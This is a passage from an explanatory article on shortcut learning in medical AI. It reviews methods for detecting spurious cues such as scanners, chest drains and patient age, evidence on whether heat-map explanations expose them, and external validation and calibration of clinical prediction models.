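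Step 3 is harder in diagnosis because the disease itself changes the image. If most portable X-rays show pneumonia, a network could guess the scanner by recognising pneumonia, and the scanner would seem detectable even if it left no trace in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on patients with the disease and patients without it. They don't split patients when the features influence the outcome, as in predicting death, because the split can create an association between unrelated features. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injuries and disease are unrelated in patients as a whole.

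They audited 25,331 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2019, a public collection, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

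Image height has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic a photograph came from. The networks could still predict the original height after the researchers resized every photograph to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour, the usual concerns in fairness research, would have missed the three riskiest attributes.

To estimate how much accuracy a network could lose when an attribute has a utility of only 0.05, the researchers planted an artificial mark in the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis in training. They then tested the networks on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. A mark with about the same utility as the year or the image height lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real attribute is harder to detect and seldom reverses completely at a new hospital.

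The audit ranks attributes that may be shortcuts, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge each one. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, highly detectable attributes included a missing temperature, ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure. Ventilator use may be good evidence that a patient could die, or it may reflect local habits in using ventilators, and the audit can't distinguish between the two.

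In two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in doctors' notes, medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. Specialty overlapped with both, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the children's clinic patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat patients differently by race or sex without using either directly.

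An earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably flagged artefacts that were nearly invisible to people. Both versions can test only attributes that someone has recorded.

### Can a model succeed without the medical evidence?

Developers can check for a shortcut by training a baseline model that has no access to the signs of disease and should therefore fail. If it does well anyway, the dataset contains other information that predicts the label. The simplest such baseline uses only the hospital's name, which was enough for an AUC of 0.861 in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues. Developers can run the same test with any other administrative column. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) look for similar shortcuts in hip X-rays.

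To find shortcuts in image data, developers cover the medically relevant area and train a model on what is left. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and photographs of the retina. Networks trained on X-rays with a rectangle over both lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia, while a logistic regression on tabular data reached only 0.72 and 0.60. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. On the retinal photographs, the results were closer to what the researchers expected of an unbiased model.

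A model can sometimes detect disease without a shortcut even when the lungs are masked out of the image. An enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, and some of the fluid in an effusion may lie outside a mask that follows the visible lung. Pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself, so success at detecting it without the lungs is harder to explain without a shortcut.

Researchers have found signs of shortcuts in other datasets using similar tests. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* describes networks whose accuracy barely changed when the lungs were removed from the images. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, cite a 2019 experiment in which networks classified skin lesions from images with every clinically meaningful part removed. When Trivedi and colleagues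 restored the lesion's outline, which doctors use in diagnosis, their network did no better than networks without it.

*Beyond Classification* (2026) applies the idea to the internal features of a network trained on breast ultrasound images. On a measure of how well the features separated the diagnoses, with a maximum of 1, whole images scored 0.751, the background alone 0.631 and the lesion alone 0.250. The lesion score may be low partly because cut-out lesions differ from the whole images the network was trained on. Training a new network on each type of image, as Sourget and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

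Masking the lungs can also introduce a cue. Pneumonia blurs the edges of the lungs, so software that outlines them may draw a different shape for sick patients, and a network could diagnose from that shape. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* tests this by covering the lungs with plain rectangles instead. The results did not change significantly, so the outline was probably not the cue in that study.

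Cropping away an image's border may not remove a shortcut, even if the border predicts the disease. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that networks performed as before after researchers masked everything outside the lungs in the COVIDx images. One of the networks found 80% of the covid-19 cases in COVIDx but only 43% of those in a Spanish collection. The researchers concluded that the bias came from overall differences in contrast and noise, which are present inside the lungs too.

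If a baseline fails, that is only partly reassuring, because the shortcut may be in data the baseline was not given. For example, a network trained only on the border of an X-ray would have no access to a chest drain in the middle.

### Why a model may encode an attribute without using it

Suppose a network's last layer produces two numbers, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for image contrast. The network multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0 to get its prediction. A second classifier trained on both numbers could identify the scanner from the contrast, so the network encodes the scanner. But it doesn't rely on that information, because changing the contrast would not affect the diagnosis.

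A model must encode an attribute to use it as a shortcut, so a team that finds no encoding can stop worrying about that attribute. But finding that the model encodes it is only weak evidence that the model relies on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites work on synthetic brain scans in which networks encoded signals that they did not use for their main task.

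Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test of reliance. They reasoned that if a model uses age as a shortcut, making it encode age more strongly should also make its errors depend more on age. They tested this on NIH chest X-rays:

1. Train a network to predict both effusion and age from the same internal features.
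2. Vary how much the age task affects those features. A positive setting makes the network encode age more strongly, while a negative one pushes age information out.
3. Train the network at 25 settings, five times each, which gives 125 models.
4. Freeze each model's features and train a simple predictor of age on them. The smaller its error, the more strongly the model encodes age.
5. Measure how much each model's sensitivity and false-positive rate change with the patient's age.
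6. Calculate the correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5 across the models.

The ordinary effusion model encoded age only weakly. The simple predictor's age estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The researchers then dropped some patients to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker. They also tested a model for skin conditions, and in that data acne patients were much younger than the others.

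| Task | Mean age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, stronger link | 11 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced data | about 0 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | 19 years | −0.18 (p = 0.07) |

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a low age error means strong encoding. Encoding alone is a poor guide, as the second and third rows show. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data treated all ages almost alike, but in those trained with the stronger link, the odds of a positive result changed by about 47% per decade of age, even among patients with the same disease status.

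The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues interpret it as unequal performance without a shortcut, despite the large age gap. The models missed more acne in older patients, perhaps because there were fewer examples or because acne looks different at that age. But the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut for effusion, so the acne test is weak evidence against a shortcut.

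The test also revealed a shortcut in a model that detects an enlarged heart. Retrained versions of the model that encoded race more strongly had more unequal performance. Some of the retrained versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so in this case the test also provided a way to fix the problem.

The test detects whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Developers need to know the attribute for every patient and have enough patients in each group to measure unequal performance. They also have to check that step 2 changes the encoding over a wide range, or the correlation will mean little.

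### What happens when someone changes the cue?

Editing a patient's data tests a finished model more directly. Developers change the suspected cue, leave the clinical content alone and measure how much the prediction changes. With tabular data, this means changing one entry. In hospital A's logistic regression, changing "fixed scanner" to "portable scanner" raises the same patient's predicted risk from 5% to 67%.

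Images must be edited more carefully. To test whether a network relies on a chest drain, someone has to erase the drain without altering the lung behind it, and the smudge left by the edit might itself change the network's output. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped left-right markers, they included a good control for this by also swapping random patches of the same size.

If the prediction changes far more than in the controls, the model relies on the cue for that patient, but the edit doesn't show whether it should. Changing the suppressor variable x₂ from the two-feature example would also change the prediction, although x₂ is useful wherever the two features share their noise. Developers have to repeat the edit on many patients to learn how often a cue matters.

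If removing a cue from an image doesn't change the model's prediction, the result is harder to interpret than if the prediction changes. When an image contains two cues and either is enough for a confident diagnosis, removing one may have little effect even if the model uses both. Some cues also can't be cut out because they aren't confined to one area, such as the traces of race that networks could detect in almost any part of an X-ray.

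### The chest drain study

Comparing subgroups requires no editing, because the test set already contains patients with and without the cue. In the best-known example, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a chest X-ray network that Zech had trained on the NIH collection. One of its 14 labels was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

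The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist then looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The dataset had no labels for drains, so the radiologist added them to the test set.

| | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All pneumothorax cases | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
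| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, which meant that doctors had already found and treated the condition. These patients are usually out of danger. An alarm would be useful for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill. A hospital that bought the network for its AUC of 0.87 would get an AUC closer to 0.77 for these untreated patients.

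The three AUCs cannot all use the same comparison patients. If they did, the overall AUC would be the average of the other two weighted by the number of cases, which is about 0.91. This limits how exactly we can compare them, but the difference of 0.17 between the subgroups is large.

A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the network uses the drain, because patients with drains may also have lungs that are easier to classify. In the same study, a network for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to detect, which is enough to explain that gap.

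*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds to the evidence that networks use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. It investigates why networks detect the condition better in one sex than in the other. Men and women in the data had drains at different rates. On X-rays from CheXpert, the difference in performance was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced them (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut caused much of the gap. A team that had compared only men and women would have found the gap but could easily have attributed it to sex instead of drains.

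Differences in patient mix can mislead in the same way. If one group has more hard cases, a model will do worse on that group even if it handles each kind of case equally well in every group. To avoid this, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same combination of findings and labels for each demographic group.

How could a team find such a subgroup without a lucky observation? Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways:

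- Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This takes a lot of their time, and they may leave out the one that matters.
- A radiologist can look through the errors, as happened with the drains. This depends on noticing a pattern, which is hard if the subgroup is rare.
- Software can group the test images by the network's internal features, and a person can then inspect the groups with the most errors.

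The software divided the pneumothorax cases into a group with many errors and a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the first group and 84% in the second, so a person inspecting the groups would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. The software worked less well on X-rays of arms and legs, where one subgroup, patients with metal implants, made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

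*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a limit of this approach. Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, so poor image quality might cause errors without forming a separate group in the network's features.

### Estimating external performance without external data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a test that doesn't require guessing in advance what the shortcut might be. They randomly shuffle the pixels of every X-ray, so that no lungs, ribs or heart remain, and train a network on the result. The network should do no better than chance. If it does better, it must be using the number of pixels at each brightness level, which shuffling doesn't change and which varies with the scanner and its settings.

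They then subtract the shuffled model's advantage over chance from the normal model's AUC:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

If the portable scanner in hospital A makes images slightly darker, a model that uses only this difference would have an AUC of 0.85 both before and after shuffling. The estimate would be 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.50, which matches the model's AUC in hospital B.

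The researchers tested the method on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients, including heart tracings (ECGs), recordings of breathing and written discharge summaries, in which they shuffled the words and the letters within them. These are some of the results:

| Data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
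| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Breathing sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The internal AUC was too high by 0.20 on average, which the researchers describe as an overestimate of up to 20%. Their own estimate was too low by 0.04 on average. Some errors cancel in that average, but the typical absolute error was still only about 0.05. Their estimate was closer than the internal AUC in 8 of 11 comparisons. The internal AUC was more accurate for the CheXpert model, whose performance fell little in transfer.

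The method assumes that any information that survives shuffling is useless at other hospitals. This was generally true, as models trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of just 0.52 on shuffled data from other hospitals. The ECGs were the clearest exception. Their AUC on shuffled external data was 0.60, and the estimate was 0.18 too low. One of the two diagnoses was thickened heart muscle, which can raise the voltages on the tracing. Shuffling preserves the voltages, so the method may have treated a real sign of disease as bias.

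The estimate can also be too high. Shuffling destroys any cue that depends on position, such as the height of the shoulders in the covid-19 X-rays, so the shuffled model can't reveal it. The method also doesn't account for other changes, such as a hospital replacing X-rays with CT scans. And since it produces only a number, a team with a poor result still has to find out which cue is responsible.

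### Cues that nobody recorded

Running many tests doesn't necessarily find more shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines a dozen detectors that examine a network's internal features. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of them still reported one. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms, but the same rule would have missed a weak planted shortcut that only five detected.

Most of these tests start from a named attribute. G-AUDIT needs a column for it, Brown and colleagues' test needs its value for each patient, and editing a cue requires someone to have thought of it first. Covering the lungs, shuffling the pixels and grouping the errors need no named cue, but a person must then work out what the model is using. Hospitals can make the search easier by keeping the scanner model, the ward and the time of each order with the data, but they are less likely to have a column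 for ink on the skin or a drain in the chest. The radiologist found the drains by looking through the network's mistakes, and Zech and colleagues found the reversed images from Mount Sinai's emergency department by looking through the X-rays.

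## Do explanations of predictions reveal shortcuts?

Searching through a network's mistakes would be quicker if each prediction came with an explanation of what it depended on. For images, this is usually a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the prediction. For tables of patient data, it is usually a set of feature attributions, such as LIME or SHAP scores. Developers hope that shortcuts will be easy to see in these explanations.

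### How to make an explanation

Grad-CAM is a widely used heat-map method because, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* explains, it works on many kinds of image network without retraining them. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which is a stack of small grids that each respond to a different pattern. In ResNet-50, a common network, an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels produces grids of 7 by 7 cells. The method has four steps:

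1. Choose a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and take the network's score for it.
2. For each grid, calculate how much the score would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly, averaged over its cells. This average is the grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together, and set any negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

The map shows where in the image the network found patterns that raised the pneumonia score, but not what those patterns were. A bright patch over the ribs could come from a fracture, thin bones or the contrast of the scan. The map is also coarse, since each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

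A feature attribution compares a patient with a reference. For example, the delirium model from the section on transfer predicts a risk of 3.7% for an 80-year-old with a disease of the central nervous system, and 0.3% for a 68-year-old without one. Age contributes 0.127 × 12 = 1.52 to the difference in z, and the disease contributes 0.90. These contributions are the Shapley values, which are easy to calculate here because z is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a model whose inputs interact, the effect of changing the age depends on which other inputs have already changed, so the Shapley value averages that effect over every possible order of changes.

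According to Gjølbye and colleagues, LIME makes many altered copies of an input, each with some randomly chosen parts replaced by a neutral value, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores that make up the explanation. KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, does the same but weights the copies differently.

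The scores show which entries move this model's prediction for this patient but, because of suppressor variables, not which entries are related to the disease. They don't identify shortcuts either. In hospital A's logistic regression, an attribution would trace a high predicted risk to the portable scanner, but a reader would still have to recognise it as a shortcut.

### Artefacts that heat maps have exposed

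The case for explanations rests mainly on examples in which someone inspected an explanation and saw that the model relied on something absurd. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) mention a well-known example in which LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Haufe and colleagues cite another in which explanations helped researchers discover that a network relied on a watermark.

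Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. After auditing covid-19 networks, DeGrave and colleagues wanted explanation methods to be required before any medical AI is used in routine practice, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*.

Routine inspection can also turn up suspicious cases. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray network from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified images. In 93, the highlighted area lay at least partly on the lungs or chest, but nine maps visibly highlighted artefacts. Accuracy alone would not have identified those nine cases, because the network had classified all 100 images correctly.

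In each of these examples, a person could see the cue and recognise it as irrelevant. The examples also don't show how often people look at explanations and miss a shortcut, because people can't report shortcuts they didn't notice.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of predictions reveal shortcuts by planting shortcuts in training data. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added one of three cues to every training image in a single class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background.

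They then confirmed that each network used its cue. They took images that the network had placed in other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the class that had carried the cue in training. If more than 85% moved, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. They also trained normal networks, in which adding any of the cues moved fewer than 10% of the images.

For images with a tag, an ideal heat map of a shortcut network would highlight only the tag. The researchers measured how closely the actual maps resembled this ideal, on a scale where identical images score 1 and two random images score close to 0. They did the same for normal networks, which ignored the tag.

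| Method | Hand X-rays: network uses tag / ignores it | Knee X-rays: uses / ignores | Dogs: uses / ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as much when the network didn't. For dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag better when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it. A developer who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted has therefore learned little, unless she also has a map from a network known to be sound. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

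Someone who doesn't suspect that a network relies on a tag may only look at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps of shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The maps from the first three methods did differ between the networks, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image. A developer also wouldn't normally have a network without the shortcut for comparison.

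The study tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, the results did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal networks. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. If the network relied on the tag, tagged images ranked higher, but only when the image being explained also had a tag.

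Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants who weren't warned gave a network that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among participants who were warned, only those given TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

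*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, even if a measurement can separate the explanations of sound networks from those of faulty ones, a developer with a single network has to notice the problem by eye.

More recent work with planted signals has tried to reduce the false alarms. Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 artificial images in which the class depended only on small shapes made of blocks, so they knew which pixels mattered. In some versions, the background noise was correlated between neighbouring pixels, which turned background pixels into suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from an explanation such as LIME's and then checks which features vary with the explained output among similar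 training examples. It gave less importance to irrelevant pixels than the established methods. This helps show which features are associated with the disease, but it wouldn't identify a shortcut as spurious, because a shortcut is also associated with the disease in the training data.

### Do heat maps match radiologists' marks?

A heat map meant to reassure a doctor that the network found the disease should at least highlight the right place. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps from seven methods with the areas that radiologists marked for 10 common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that every method consistently did worse than the radiologists.

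Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on conditions that were small or had complex shapes. It also located a condition less well when the network was less confident. Yet a doctor has most reason to consult the map when a finding is small or the network is unsure.

A map may match the diseased area poorly for two reasons. The network may be using something outside that area, in which case the map is a useful warning, or the map may misrepresent the network. In *Beyond Classification*, the breast ultrasound study from the previous section, a type of network called a vision transformer diagnosed images reliably, but its map put the highest relevance outside the lesion. ResNet-50's maps tended to highlight the lesion itself. The transformer may have relied on the background. However, *Beyond Classification* also cites evidence that transformers can store information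 about the whole image in unrelated patches, so a bright patch in the background may contain information from the lesion.

A good match doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A chest drain lies beside the collapsed lung it treats, so a coarse map could look entirely correct even if the network is detecting the drain. The map could also look correct if the network relies on the contrast of the whole image.

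### Can doctors spot a biased model?

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

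The first two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the participants' unaided accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three of them from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

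The Hospitalist gives the main results:

| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Participants were 73% accurate on their own. A biased model reduced their accuracy to about 62% without heat maps and 64% with them, so the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. Most of the loss came from false positives, in which participants accepted a diagnosis of a disease the patient didn't have.

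The researchers meant the faults to be obvious. The biased models' heat maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones whose low density indicates old age. A real shortcut would often be harder to notice. But the study was an online survey, and participants might have been more careful with real patients. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. That put them in much the same position as the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study who had no warning, so training might improve the result.

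The format of the explanation may also have made the bias hard to recognise. To understand a map that highlights the spine and collar bones, a doctor has to guess that the network is estimating the patient's age and using it to predict pneumonia. The researchers suggest that a description in words might work better.

### Comparing heat maps across models

A doctor in that study saw only three biased predictions. A developer can generate thousands of heat maps and look for a pattern no single image would reveal. Achara and colleagues turned this into a statistical test called OSCAR, published in December 2025. It requires three networks:

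- the test network, which developers want to check
- a baseline network, trained on the same task with data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is unrelated to the disease
- an attribute network, trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every heat map into the same regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image, and takes each region's median rank across all images. This produces one ranking per network. The test and attribute networks might agree simply because both look at the middle of the chest, so OSCAR first uses the baseline network's ranks to predict theirs with a straight line. For each region r, the errors of these predictions are t for the test network and a for the attribute network. The partial correlation is then

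ρ = Σ tᵣaᵣ / √(Σ tᵣ² × Σ aᵣ²)

A value near 1 means that the test network departs from the baseline in the same regions as a network trained to predict sex. The regions with the largest products tᵣaᵣ contribute most to the correlation, and OSCAR plots these products as a map of the suspected shortcut.

For one test, the researchers selected 10,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, 99.5% of which showed either women with fluid around the lungs or men without it. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for another network. It was 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, also with sex as the attribute. As the researchers added more X-rays of women without fluid and men with it to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero.

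OSCAR succeeded here, but testing whether the network's features encode sex would have failed. A simple classifier could predict sex almost as well from the baseline network's features (AUC 0.909) as from the ResNet-50 test network's (AUC 0.924).

Locating the shortcut was harder. In photographs of faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and the possible shortcut was gender, the map highlighted the lower face. On the X-rays, the contributing regions were spread across the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. The researchers then tried to correct the networks by reducing the influence of the suspect regions. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% for the ResNet-50 face network. It rose from 26% to 30% for one X-ray network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other.

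OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images, so that regions are comparable across them, and heat maps that reflect what the networks do. The baseline may contain shortcuts of its own. Most importantly, developers have to name the attribute in advance and know its value for enough patients to build balanced data. With such data they could compare accuracy between groups, which also exposed the shortcut in these experiments. OSCAR mainly adds the shortcut's location, but it found no clear location in the X-rays.

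### Are explanations a safeguard?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations give doctors false reassurance. Haufe and colleagues describe how this could happen. A radiologist will probably trust a cancer diagnosis if a map explaining the model's prediction highlights a patch of tissue she also considers cancerous, but the map shows only that the model responded to something in that area.

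The evidence on single decisions mostly supports the critics. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review also reports a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for trust. Clinicians may therefore trust heat maps more than the measured benefit justifies.

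Others accept this criticism but defend explanations as a tool for auditing models. An auditor can tolerate more errors than a doctor treating a patient, because only the auditor can test an explanation by experiment. If a heat map wrongly suggests that a network relies on a marker, the auditor can swap the marker on a few hundred images, as DeGrave and colleagues did on a smaller scale, and discover that the prediction hardly changes.

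Haufe and colleagues are also sceptical about auditing, arguing that a method that can't distinguish features associated with the disease from suppressors can't be used to answer questions about confounding. This is a good reason not to treat an explanation as conclusive, but the objection matters less if the auditor uses explanations only to decide what to test next. A larger problem is that some shortcuts, like the blur, never appear in the heat maps, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a thousand maps has little reason to conclude that the network is sound.

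## What should a test at other hospitals show?

An auditor who has found nothing suspicious can still test the model on patients from a hospital whose data was not used in training. The auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut first, because a model that relies on one will do worse wherever the cue is no longer associated with the disease. How much the test reveals depends on how far the new patients, machines and routines differ from the old ones, and on what the researchers measure.

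### Four test designs, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test uses later patients from the same hospital. Developers might train on patients treated up to 2023 and test on those treated in 2024. This can reveal that a new treatment or scanner has made the model less accurate. But a shortcut based on the hospital's routine will usually still work a year later, so the model will pass the test while still relying on it.

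Developers with data from several hospitals can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every hospital. Statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. Benovic, Ajlani and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing a machine learning algorithm for delirium prediction*, did this with a model that predicts delirium in patients aged 70 or over having planned surgery. They built it for SURGE-Ahead, a German project to help surgical teams care for older people. The model is a linear formula with 15 inputs, including dementia, frailty and the length of the operation. Their data covered 878 patients at five centres, 209 of whom developed delirium.

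The AUC was 0.82 on the training patients and 0.81 on a random fifth of patients held out from the same centres, which suggests little overfitting. On centres left out of training, it averaged 0.76 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.79). If the 15 inputs stayed the same in every round, this average may be slightly too high, because the inputs were chosen partly using data from the left-out centre.

The drop doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Delirium followed 36% of the heart and blood vessel operations but only 16% of the orthopaedic ones. If some centres mostly do one kind of surgery, their patients are more alike and harder to rank by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 cardiovascular models in which this effect explained about a third of the drop in AUC.

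A larger example comes from Japan. Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, used data on 35,702 operations at three hospitals. Within 30 days, 10.9% of the patients had died or had a serious complication, usually an infection. The researchers fitted a logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees, and tested them in three ways:

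| Test patients | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth, same hospitals | 0.808–0.825 | 0.887–0.954 |
| Later patients, same hospitals | 0.826–0.838 | 1.000–1.048 |
| Each hospital left out in turn | 0.810–0.817 | 0.875–0.902 |

A team that tested only on later patients would have thought the calibration was nearly perfect. However, the change of hospital may not be the main reason for the lower slopes in the last row, since the random split within the same hospitals also gave slopes below 1. The AUC barely fell at hospitals that were not in the training data, but this is less impressive because all three hospitals belong to one medical school and work under the same payment system.

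A fully independent site has its own management, laboratory and records system. Ideally, the developers lock the model before a separate team tests it, so nobody can adjust it after a disappointing result.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and stores its predictions without showing them to doctors. The researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. This can expose problems that are hard to see in old records. For example, the length of the operation is one of the delirium model's strongest predictors, but nobody knows it until the operation ends. To get a warning before then, staff would have to enter the planned length, whereas Benovic and colleagues calculated their AUCs with the actual length. A silent trial is the strongest of the four designs for the hospital that runs it, but it provides little evidence about how the model would perform at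 other hospitals.

### Are the predicted risks right?

Researchers measure calibration at a new hospital by fitting a logistic regression with the model's own prediction as the only input:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × (predicted log odds)

The calibration slope is b. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it measures whether the predictions are too low overall (a positive intercept) or too high (a negative one). Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 10% risk and another 500 a 40% risk, and the same thing happens at two new hospitals:

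| | Events predicted | Events at hospital 1 | Events at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 patients at 10% | 50 | 75 | 26 |
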